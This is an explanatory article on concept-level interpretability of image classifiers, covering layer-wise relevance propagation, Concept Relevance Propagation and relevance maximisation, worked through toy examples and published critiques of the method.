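# Concept-level explanation of neural networks with relevance maximisation and semantic embeddings

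## From pixel heatmaps to concepts inside the network

Concept-level methods explain a neural network's decisions in terms of the patterns its internal parts respond to. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of weights, and no engineer decides what any one weight is for. An image classifier can therefore label photographs accurately while its developers have little idea which properties of the photographs it relies on. The older remedy is a heatmap, which uses colour to show how much each pixel contributed to the decision. Concept-level methods also identify the internal parts of the network that contributed most and show what each part responds to, usually with sample images.

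Much of this work comes from Berlin. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which computes heatmaps by passing a network's output score backwards through its layers. In 2022, a group at Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in the city, extended LRP to individual parts inside the network and called the method Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) then used a second neural network to search and name these parts.

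### Layers, channels and activations

A classifier computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The first layer receives pixel values, and the last produces a score for each class. Most layers in the image classifiers discussed here are convolutional. In these layers, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the layer's input and computes the same kind of sum at every position. The resulting grid of responses is a channel, and a layer has one channel for each filter. An activation is the strength of a response, either at one position or for the channel as a whole.

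*Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a small network that tells cats from dogs in colour images of 180 by 180 pixels. The first convolutional layer turns an image into 32 channels, each a grid of 178 by 178 numbers, and the last produces 512 channels of 7 by 7. On a test picture of a cat, one of the 32 early channels appears to respond to diagonal edges. Deeper channels carry less information about the particular picture and more about its class. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced how InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, recognises a dog's head by combining features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

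That is why researchers look in the deeper layers for concepts, which are patterns that people can understand, such as fur or stripes. Not all of them agree that the concepts are there. Olah and colleagues were convinced after studying neurons for thousands of hours, but they reported that many others in the field thought neurons that seemed to represent concepts had been misread. An internal part of a network is generally called a unit, which may be a single neuron, a whole channel or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons).

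A toy network with invented numbers is enough to follow the arithmetic. Its input is a photograph of a dog cut into three patches, with the values 1 for the head, 2 for the body and 1 for the background. It has two channels, each boiled down to one number:

- "Fur" takes the head and the body with a weight of 1 each, so its activation is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.
- "Eye" takes only the head, with a weight of 2, so its activation is 1 × 2 = 2.

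The output "dog" takes fur with a weight of 2 and eye with a weight of 1. Its score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. (A real filter would apply the same weights at every position. The toy drops this to keep the numbers few.)

### Sharing out the score

To draw a heatmap, a method has to divide the 8 among the three patches. The share that a unit or a pixel receives is its relevance. LRP starts by giving the output its whole score as relevance and then works backwards, one layer at a time, with this rule:

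R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here j is a unit in the upper layer and i is one of the units that feed it. The term z_ij is i's contribution to j, calculated as i's activation times the connecting weight, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j. R_j is the relevance already assigned to j. If i supplied a quarter of j's input, it gets a quarter of j's relevance.

In the toy network, fur contributed 6 to the output and eye contributed 2. Fur therefore receives 6/8 × 8 = 6, and eye receives 2/8 × 8 = 2. One layer down, the head supplied a third of fur's input and the body two thirds, so fur's 6 splits into 2 for the head and 4 for the body. All of eye's 2 goes to the head. The heatmap therefore has 4 on the head, 4 on the body and nothing on the background.

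The total relevance is 8 in every layer, and the totals would also match with other numbers. For a fixed unit j, the contributions z_ij add up to z_j, so the fractions z_ij / z_j add up to 1 and j passes down all of its relevance. A lower unit's relevance is the sum of everything it receives from above, so each layer has the same total as the layer above it, from the output score down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues call this a conservation law.

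The relevance assigned to the channels adds up exactly to the output only under some conditions. Many networks add a constant, the bias, to each sum. With a bias of 2, the toy output would be 10, but the channels would still get 6 and 2, and the remaining 2 would be assigned to no channel. The rule also fails where z_j is zero, so practical versions have to adjust it.

Relevance can also be negative, when a channel is evidence against "dog". If the toy example had a third channel, "feathers", with an activation of 1 and a weight of −2, the score would fall to 6, and the three channels would receive 6, 2 and −2.

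Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible explanation, as Bach and colleagues showed with a counterexample. If the score is divided in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, then in the case with feathers, fur gets 3.6 and eye and feathers get 1.2 each. The shares still add up to 6, but feathers now count in favour of a dog. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can meet, and the proportional rule is one of them.

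### What a heatmap leaves out

The toy heatmap assigns 4 to the head. Half of that came through fur and half through eye, but the heatmap doesn't show this split. If we cut the link from the head to fur and double eye's weight at the output, the score is still 8 and the heatmap is identical.

| Network | Patch | Through fur | Through eye | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Head | 2 | 2 | 4 |
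| Original | Body | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Altered | Head | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Altered | Body | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but not what it is. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022) illustrates this problem with a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The network places three faces in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60+, and all three heatmaps highlight the area around the eyes. But the units behind each prediction respond to different features. For the child, they respond to large irises and round eyes; for the young adult, to more visible white of the eye and more prominent eyebrows; and for the oldest face, to heavy wrinkles around the eyes and on the lids, and pronounced tear sacs beside a large nose. Someone who had only the heatmaps could correctly report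 that the network uses the eye region, but not which features led to each prediction.

This matters most when the network gets the right answer by relying on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the answer in the data but should not decide it. For example, a watermark might appear mostly on pictures of one class. A model that relies on the watermark can score well in tests but fail when the watermark is missing.

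Such models are commonly called Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early twentieth century. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading involuntary cues in the questioner's posture and face. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), machine learning researchers adopted the term for models that learn unintended cues from their training data instead of the relevant features.

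Heatmaps can expose some of these cases. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an older, non-neural image classifier that was good at recognising horses. Its heatmaps centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the horse prediction considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

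The tag was easy to notice because it sat in a corner, away from the horse. If the spurious feature had been a colour or texture on the horse itself, the heatmap would have highlighted the horse and looked reasonable. Even a feature at the edge of the picture can escape notice. A neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. They missed this when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

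### Explaining a decision and explaining a unit

A heatmap is a local explanation, which means it explains one decision on one input. A global explanation describes the model in general, such as what a unit encodes. The standard global technique is activation maximisation (ActMax), which describes a unit by the inputs that activate it most. These inputs may be synthetic images or pictures from a dataset. A picture used this way is called a reference example, and it is often cropped to the part that matters.

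Both kinds are incomplete. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, point out that typical cases for an output are of little use for understanding a particular input, such as one near the boundary between two classes. In the toy network, a page of furry animals would show what the fur channel responds to, but not whether fur affected the output for this photograph. The local calculation assigns 6 to one channel and 2 to the other, but does not show what either channel encodes.

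Achtibat and colleagues aim to combine the two in what they call a "glocal" explanation. CRP restricts LRP to paths through chosen units. In the toy network, this gives fur its own heatmap, with a relevance of 2 on the head and 4 on the body. Relevance maximisation (RelMax), which is used alongside CRP, selects reference examples by how much a unit contributed to an output.

All of this is simplest if each unit encodes one concept, but many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether a subtle shared feature might explain the combination and concluded that it did not. A relevance of 6 for such a neuron does not show which concept it responded to, and a one-word label for it will sometimes be wrong.

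### Embeddings and CLIP

Reference examples are pictures that someone still has to look at. For a computer to sort or name units by meaning, researchers first need a numerical measure of how similar two pictures are in content. They usually use an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that a trained model computes for an input. The model is trained to give inputs with similar content vectors that lie close together.

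Cosine similarity measures that closeness as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Length has no effect, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, have a similarity of 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a similarity of 0.

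CLIP is a model that gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has one encoder for images and another for text. Training compares every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text in the batch, and adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all the others. As a result, a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" end up with similar embeddings, an example from the overview *Generative Models* (2026).

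CLIP helps explain networks because it places pictures and words in one space. If a unit's reference examples have a position there, one can measure the unit's distance to another unit or to a typed word. Nobody has to annotate the pictures for this, because CLIP's training used text that already accompanied images online. But what counts as similar then depends on a second neural network and any faults it has.

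### Three questions for any method

The first question about a concept-level method is how it links units to a decision. LRP did this in the toy network by assigning relevance scores of 6 to the fur unit and 2 to the eye unit. A method that uses only activations may describe a unit well without showing that the decision depended on it.

The toy network's channels came with names, but a channel in a real network has only an index number. A person looking at reference examples, or a model such as CLIP, has to work out what the channel represents and name it, and that name can be wrong.

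People may also have to annotate images, look through reference examples or draw up a list of candidate names by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues found expert analysis of individual heatmaps too laborious and costly to scale, and Dreyer and colleagues object to inspecting units one by one for much the same reason. Even the small cat-and-dog network above has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer.

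## Tracing a bird classification through single channels

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) runs LRP backwards from one output, but at a chosen layer it keeps only the relevance of selected units and sets the rest to zero. The remaining relevance continues down to the pixels, producing a concept-conditional heatmap of the parts of the image that supplied the evidence passing through the selected units.

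### Masking the backward pass

A small change to the toy network is enough to show this. Replace its three patches with two pixels, A and B. Pixel A contributes 2 to fur and 0.5 to eye, and pixel B contributes 1 to fur and 1.5 to eye. The activations are still 3 and 2, and the score for "dog" is still 8. To get the heatmap for fur:

1. Start with the 8 at the output "dog" and ignore every other output.
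2. Pass it down one layer. Fur receives 6 and eye receives 2.
3. Set eye's 2 to zero, because only fur is in the chosen set.
4. Pass fur's 6 down to the pixels. A supplied two thirds of fur's input and gets 4, and B gets 2.

Without step 3, the eye channel would add 0.5 to pixel A and 1.5 to pixel B, giving the ordinary heatmap values of 4.5 and 3.5. The two pixels would then look almost equally important, although A supplied twice as much of the evidence from fur as B.

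As a formula, CRP is the LRP rule with one extra factor:

R(i from j | θ) = (z_ij / z_j) × m_j × R_j(θ)

The conditions θ are the chosen output and the chosen units in each layer. The mask m_j is 1 if unit j is in the chosen set for its layer and 0 otherwise. In a layer with no conditions, m_j is 1 for every unit. R_j(θ) is the relevance that reached unit j after any masking in higher layers. In a convolutional layer, the mask applies to whole channels, so a chosen channel keeps its relevance at every position.

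Conditions can be combined, and the easiest way to see how is to list every path from a pixel to the output.

| Path | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A → fur → dog | 4 |
| B → fur → dog | 2 |
| A → eye → dog | 0.5 |
| B → eye → dog | 1.5 |

Conditions within a layer are combined with a logical OR. If the set contains both fur and eye, a path counts if it runs through either of them, and the heatmap is again 4.5 and 3.5. Across layers, the conditions are combined with an AND. The output "dog" is also a condition, so a path has to run through fur and end at "dog", which excludes paths from fur to outputs such as "cat".

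AND and OR refer to paths, not to the contents of the picture. Relevance can be negative, so two units joined by OR may partly cancel, making their heatmap fainter than that of either one alone.

The mask affects only the backward pass, after the network has computed its score with all its units. The heatmap for fur therefore doesn't show what the network would have done with fur alone. Finding that out requires switching off the other units and running the network again.

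Because LRP conserves relevance, the values in a unit's conditional heatmap add up to the unit's total relevance. For fur, the total is 4 + 2 = 6, or 75% of the score. Achtibat and colleagues rank all the units in a layer by relevance and take the top ones, so users don't have to guess which to choose. Computing the heatmaps for the top channels took less than a second on a single graphics card.

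### The Northern Flicker

Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a ResNet34, a 34-layer network with shortcuts that let signals skip some layers. They had trained it to identify bird species, and it classified 76% of test images correctly. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. As in the age example, the heatmap did not show what the network had detected there or how much it mattered compared with the plumage.

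The researchers then looked at five highly relevant channels in a middle layer. They named each one after viewing sample images for it, and call these interpretations subjective.

| Channel | Reading | Where its relevance lies |
|---|---|---|
| 210 and 130 | Dots | Torso |
| 10 | Red spot | Head, with some in the tail |
| 187 | Black eyes | Head |
| 19 | Elongated dots and stripes | Wings |

The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction. Someone with only the ordinary heatmap would probably have said that the network recognised the bird by its head.

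Even a leading channel may carry only a small share of a decision. When VGG-16, an older image classifier without shortcuts, recognised a tabby cat, the top channel in the layer under study had 5.8% of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues also found that, of the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, it took an average of 58 to account for 85% of the relevance in favour of the prediction, and 100 to account for 95%, over 250 images. A list of five channels therefore shows only the strongest evidence and may omit much of what contributed to the decision.

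A concept atlas shows several channels at once. To draw one, the researchers divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and add up each channel's relevance within each patch. Each patch gets the colour of its most relevant channel, with an overlay of dots for the second most relevant. In the flicker's atlas, "red spot" and "black eyes" are the most relevant channels at the head, and the two "dots" channels cover most of the upper body. "Red spot" also ranks second in the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe.

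The same sums can also rank the channels within one region. For a white stork, the top three channels at the beak all responded to red or orange, while those at the wing responded to textures such as parallel lines.

Other cases were much less clear. For a Gray Catbird from the same set of photographs, two of the top five channels responded to grey, but the other three had no obvious meaning. For a koala, the relevance of four of the top five channels was concentrated on the face, but the researchers could not tell what any of the four was detecting.

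### What feeds the "animal on branch" channel

Achtibat and colleagues call channel 102 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 "animal on branch". It is harder to interpret than a channel with a fairly specific name like "black eyes". Channel 102 was relevant when the network classified a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, sitting on a branch. To find out what the channel responded to, they traced its relevance into lower layers.

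They start by masking every channel in the layer except channel 102 and passing that channel's relevance down one layer. They add up the relevance that reaches each lower channel across all positions and keep the channels with the highest totals. To go down another layer, they run a separate backward pass for each channel they kept, with conditions on both layers, because a single pass would mix the contributions of all the lower channels. The result is a composition graph in which thicker lines stand for larger shares of relevance.

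For the bee-eater, some of the lower channels described the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby") and others described the plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). Part of the evidence for the species therefore came from the bird's perch. A channel called "animal in dry grassland", which was relevant for a leopard, depended even more on the setting. Its most important inputs were channels for vegetation, although some responded to the spotted coat.

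Each graph describes one image. Several combinations of lower channels can activate channel 102, and another photograph might produce a different graph.

### Four filters for buttons

If two channels respond to the same images, it is tempting to treat them as duplicates. Achtibat and colleagues looked for such groups in another version of VGG-16. For each pair of channels in the last convolutional layer, they took sample images that represent each channel, recorded where both channels activated, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two activation maps. One cluster contained filters 7, 94, 357 and 446, all of which responded to buttons or keys. (A filter and its channel share a number.)

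The researchers then fed the network one picture of a remote control and one of a laptop, and calculated each filter's relevance for the correct class.

| Filter | Sample images | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | About zero | About zero or weakly negative |

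On each picture, the activation maps of the four filters were partly similar. But round buttons counted towards a remote control and against a laptop, and keyboard layouts did the reverse. Filter 446 hardly mattered for either class but was highly relevant for a third, "typewriter keyboard".

This is possible because a unit's activation depends only on the layers below it, while its relevance also depends on how the layers above use it. This is also why the "feathers" channel in the toy network had an activation of 1 but a relevance of −2. Merging the four filters into a single "button" concept would have lost the distinction that separates the two classes.

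### Do the scores reflect what the network uses?

All of this assumes that relevance tracks what the network relies on, which critics have questioned for years. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heatmap methods by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the heatmap changes. The new network makes different predictions, so a heatmap that stays the same can't be explaining them. Guided backpropagation, a method related to LRP, failed this test because its heatmaps stayed identical after the last layer's weights were randomised.

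In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same weakness in several other methods, including widely used versions of LRP. On one test image, VGG-16's LRP heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

They traced the problem to rules such as z+, which ignores negative contributions and distributes relevance in proportion to the positive ones. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split goes from 100/0 to 60/40, then 52/48, then 50.4/49.6. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6/50.4, which is nearly the same. The total is 100 at every step, so checking for conservation would not reveal the problem.

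Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. A long enough chain of such layers turns every starting point into a multiple of the same pattern, so the last layers, which decide the class, can change only the strength of the heatmap. This happens more slowly in convolutional layers because each filter covers only a small area.

The basic LRP rule, which the toy network uses, avoids this collapse because it keeps negative contributions, but it tends to give noisy heatmaps in deep networks. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) found that a tiny perturbation changed the basic rule's heatmap on VGG-16 by 1.5%, compared with about 0.1% or less for the other rules they tested.

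Achtibat and colleagues apply a slightly stabilised form of the basic rule in the dense layers near the output, where every unit is connected to every unit in the layer below, and z+ in nearly all the convolutional layers. How much the critique affects a result therefore depends on where that result's channels are in the network.

The z+ rule affects the button result least, because those filters are in the last convolutional layer and relevance reaches them through the dense layers alone, before the rule is applied. The rule also could not have produced their opposite signs from a positive score.

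The z+ rule ignores negative contributions. This affects the composition graph for the bee-eater more, because every step below channel 102 uses the rule. The graph can therefore show what increased the channel's activation but not what reduced it.

The bird channels have more than a dozen convolutional layers above them, and Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence in a similar network, ResNet-50, even with a mixture of rules. The locations in the flicker case still look sound, because the heatmaps for "red spot" and "dots" highlight different parts of the bird, and complete convergence would have made them the same. The ranking of the channels is less certain, because relevance may have lost much of its connection to the species by the time it reaches them. One check would be to rank the channels for a different species on the same photograph and see whether the order changes.

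Defenders of LRP have replied that the randomisation check is flawed. Binder and colleagues pointed out that it ranks methods differently from tests that cover parts of the image and measure the effect on the prediction. They also showed that randomising a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of its activations. Units with large activations keep making large contributions, so we should expect some similarity between the heatmaps.

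Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue instead that removing negative terms makes the heatmap more like the input image. They proved that the heatmap is approximately a copy of the input for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters. In their view, these heatmaps show the information from the input that the network uses, not scores for individual pixels. This explains the failed checks, but it means giving up the claim that a pixel's value in the heatmap measures its importance.

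*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists modified backpropagation rules among the hidden choices that a paper should report, and links these rules to failed randomisation checks. A paper using CRP would therefore state which rule each layer uses alongside any percentage it reports.

### Relevance as a measure

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), who include two of LRP's inventors, make a different criticism in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*. They object that methods like CRP are defined only as procedures that specify how to pass relevance down, what to mask and when to stop. This makes it hard to say exactly what the scores measure, or to compare scores from different layers.

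Their Normalized Relevance Measure starts from the paths. Every complete path through the network has a relevance, and these add up to 1. The relevance of any set of units is the sum over all the paths that run through them. The rest follows the rules of probability, except that values can be negative. In the toy network, dividing each path by 8 gives:

- **Marginal relevance** of fur: 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.
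- **Joint relevance** of pixel A and fur: 0.5.
- **Conditional relevance** of pixel A given fur: 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

CRP's heatmap for fur consists of joint relevances multiplied by the score. Xiong and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, existing LRP methods fit into their framework in the same way, so CRP's results carry over with a clearer definition.

Comparable relevance scores across layers matter most in networks with shortcuts, where relevance can bypass a layer. In one ResNet34, Achtibat and colleagues found that one layer received about 52% of the relevance on average and another only 0.6%. A channel with a tenth of its layer's relevance would matter far more in the first layer than in the second. Xiong and colleagues address this by treating a shortcut as a series of copies, one in each layer it skips, so that the relevance in every layer adds up to 1.

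Normalisation does not make the underlying rule any better, however. The collapsing 60/40 network also adds up to the same total in every layer.

Gibaru and Nyiri show that several LRP rules solve the same optimisation problem. Each rule finds, among all the ways of passing relevance down without loss, the one that matches a given reference flow, and the rules differ only in that reference. They also used two such rules to study VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. The head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body, and largely through different channels. CRP found the same kind of division in the flicker.

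LRP describes how the score is shared among the inputs, not how the score would change if the inputs changed.

### Switching channels off

Achtibat and colleagues tested how the output responds by setting channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to zero one after another, again on 250 images. To cut the output by 85% on average, they had to switch off 14 of the 512 channels when they started with the most relevant, and 508 when they started with the least relevant.

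This is good evidence that the ranking picks out channels the network depends on, though the contrast is partly due to how the ranking is defined. The least relevant channels include those with negative relevance, and removing evidence against a class usually raises its score. The experiment also compares the relevance order only with its reverse, so it doesn't show that relevance ranks channels better than a simpler measure, such as activation.

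The same approach can test a particular explanation. For a photograph of a man standing in water, VGG-16 predicted "swimming trunks", but the top channels responded to skin, hair, the upper body and water. When the researchers switched off the channels most relevant on the man's skin, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly.

How good an explanation looks in such a test depends on the test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three common criteria:

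- **Sufficiency** keeps only the features that the explanation selects. The closer the score stays to the original, the better.
- **Comprehensiveness** removes those features and keeps the rest. The more the score falls, the better.
- **Infidelity** makes many changes to the input and compares the actual change in the score with the change that the explanation predicts. The smaller the error, the better.

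They proved that any two of these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, a classifier might give 5 points if fur is visible on the head or the body, and 3 points for an eye. A normal photograph of a dog scores 8. One explanation selects the fur on the head, and another selects the eye. If we keep only the selected feature, the scores are 5 and 3, so the fur explanation is better. If we instead remove only the selected feature, the score stays at 8 without the head fur, because the body fur is still visible. It falls to 5 without the eye, so the eye explanation is better on this test.

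Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both valid criteria, but the first measures what would be enough for the prediction and the second what the prediction requires. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice by what the explanation is for. For example, comprehensiveness suits someone checking whether a network can work without a spurious feature, because it measures what happens when that feature is removed.

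Shanklin and colleagues studied explanations in terms of input features, but the two removal orders in the VGG-16 experiment resemble the first two criteria. Removing the most relevant channels first tests comprehensiveness, and removing the least relevant first until only a few channels remain tests sufficiency. The ranking did well on both tests, so conclusions about the most relevant channels in that layer are fairly secure.

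For the Northern Flicker, the equivalent would be to switch off the two "dots" channels and see whether the network still recognises the bird. A large drop in recognition would confirm that the network depends on those channels, but not that "dots" is the right name for them.

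## Finding a watermark filter with relevance maximisation

Misleading sample images would have led to misleading names for the "dots" and "red spot" channels. ActMax selects samples by how strongly they activate a unit. Achtibat and colleagues proposed RelMax as a complement, which selects samples by how much the unit contributed to an output. With RelMax, they found a filter in VGG-16 that responds to watermarks.

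### Searching for the strongest activation

ActMax can create an image from scratch. It starts with random pixels and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation. It then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the rule for one step as:

x(t+1) = x(t) + γ × ∂a(x(t)) / ∂x(t)

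Here x(t) is the image after t steps, a is the unit's activation and γ sets the size of the step.

Without further constraints, this procedure often produces fine, noisy patterns instead of recognisable objects. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. One remedy is to transform the image at random after every step, which favours patterns that survive the changes. The resulting synthetic images for concepts such as "cat" and "pool table" showed exaggerated features of the right concept, but they could still be hard to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues cite a user study in which people found synthetic images harder to understand than real ones, and use existing data instead.

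To choose photographs from a dataset, one runs the network on each image and records the channel's activation at every position. A target function T then turns these activations into one number per image. Two versions are common:

- **Sum:** T(x) = Σ_i z_i(x) adds up the activations z_i over all positions i in the channel.
- **Max:** T(x) = max_i z_i(x) takes only the highest activation.

Suppose a channel has four positions. A photograph of a lawn gives activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and a photograph of a single flower gives 0, 0, 0 and 6. The lawn scores higher under the sum target, by 8 to 6, and the flower scores higher under the max target, by 6 to 2. The sum therefore gives higher scores to textures and other patterns that cover much of an image, while the max gives higher scores to images with one small, strongly activating feature. Setting negative activations to zero before summing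 prevents them from cancelling positive ones.

The last step sorts all the images from the highest target value to the lowest and keeps the first k, called the top-k set. Achtibat and colleagues usually show eight images.

### Cropping and masking the examples

Real photographs contain more than one thing. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* gives the example of a unit whose top images all show a cat and a basketball. We cannot tell from the images alone whether the unit responds to the cat, the ball or both.

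Achtibat and colleagues narrow this down by cropping each image to the receptive field of the most active or most relevant neuron, which is the part of the image that can affect that neuron. They find the receptive field with an LRP rule that ignores the weights and gives every connected input an equal share of the relevance. Any pixel that receives a share lies in the receptive field.

In deep layers, the receptive field can cover most of the image, so cropping may not remove much. The researchers therefore compute a CRP heatmap that starts from the filter's own activation. They smooth the heatmap and black out every part of the crop where it falls below a threshold, which is 40% of the maximum in their examples. The heatmap can also start from a class output, and it then highlights where the filter contributed to that class.

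Masking can change the interpretation completely. One filter's top images included a bird with a striking red dot on its head and a drilling machine with a blue spark. Masking left only the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks to the right of the machine. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that the dot and the blue spark had distracted them too. A top image for another filter showed a field of flowers, but the filter had responded only to some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner.

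### From activation to relevance

RelMax keeps the ranking step and the top-k set but replaces each activation with a relevance score:

- **Sum:** T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)
- **Max:** T(x) = max_i R_i(x | θ)

R_i(x | θ) is the relevance at position i for image x, and θ contains the CRP conditions, including the chosen output.

The two methods can give different results even in a network with two inputs and one output, y = ReLU(x1 − x2), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose we want an example for the unit x1 and have two images, P and Q.

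| Image | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 | y | Relevance of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

ActMax picks P because x1 is 5 on P and only 3 on Q. But on P, x2 outweighs x1 and the output is zero, so there is no relevance to pass down. On Q, x1 contributes 3 to a sum of 2, so LRP gives it a relevance of 3/2 × 2 = 3. LRP gives x2 a relevance of −1/2 × 2 = −1, and the total is 2, as conservation requires. RelMax picks Q because x1 has more relevance there than on P.

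In this network, the relevance of x1 equals its activation whenever y is above zero. RelMax is therefore ActMax restricted to the images where x1 affected the output. A unit in a real network feeds many units above it, with different weights, so the two methods' rankings can differ more.

The input that RelMax picks also depends on the output. Suppose the same network has a second output, v = ReLU(x1 + x2). The value of v is 11 on P and 4 on Q. The relevance of x1 for v is 5 on P and 3 on Q, so RelMax now picks P. ActMax also picks P, but it would do so for any output.

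With a real classifier, this lets us collect a separate set of examples for each class. The top examples for filter 457 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer are mixed and contain a lot of red. Achtibat and colleagues split the examples by the three classes to which the filter contributed most on average, and got strawberries, the stripes on ambulances and the fleshy red growths on hens' heads. Their only obvious common feature is colour. Another filter was most relevant for thimbles, chain mail and a spotted wading bird called a limpkin, which suggests that it responds to regular, dot-like textures.

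Collecting such sets does not require labelled images, because LRP can start from the "strawberry" output for any picture. With ActMax, someone would first have to pick out the strawberry pictures. Even then, a high activation might come from something else in the picture, or count as evidence against "strawberry".

RelMax needs a backward pass for every image, and another for each additional output, but the amount of computation is still modest. Achtibat and colleagues used 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and covered all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. Collecting both the most activating and the most relevant examples took 21 minutes on one graphics card, and preparing the crops and masks took another 28. This has to happen only once for each network and dataset.

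### How far the two rankings differ

Achtibat and colleagues compared activation with relevance in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. For one channel, they calculated the average activation and average relevance of each neuron (one per position) and found a correlation of 0.111, so the neurons that were most active on average were hardly more relevant than the rest. They also compared the activation and relevance of one strongly activating neuron across images and found a correlation of 0.547.

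The correlation of 0.547 is more directly related to how examples are chosen, because ActMax and RelMax both rank images for a fixed unit. It means a linear relationship accounts for about 30% of the variation. Because it describes a single neuron, it shows that the rankings can differ but not how much they usually do.

The researchers also compared the two methods on every channel in VGG-16's convolutional layers. With the sum target for both, the ActMax and RelMax sets had less than 30% of their images in common on average. Some of this difference is harmless, especially in the early layers. If a channel responds to red stripes, thousands of images will contain a suitable patch, so two sets with no image in common may both show red stripes.

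In other cases, the two sets suggest different concepts. Channel 350, in the second-to-last convolutional layer of VGG-16, responds to both cars and coarse patterns. Of the ten classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles, such as ambulances, minibuses and fire engines, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The top images show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse texture. When the researchers ranked classes by relevance instead, the top three were alligator, limousine and crocodile, and the images were mostly grey.

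Their explanation is that the bananas and artichokes resemble reptile scales in structure but are far more colourful. Strong colour raises the activation without making the channel more useful for recognising anything. To check this, they compared the top image from each method. For the alligator that RelMax ranked first, channel 350 was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. For the ambulance that ActMax ranked first, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

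This comparison is weaker than it looks. RelMax chose the alligator image because the channel's relevance was high there, so a high percentage was almost guaranteed. A channel ranked 27th out of 512 can still be relevant, since a prediction can draw on dozens of channels, and limousines are also cars. The ranking of whole classes is stronger evidence for reptiles than these two images.

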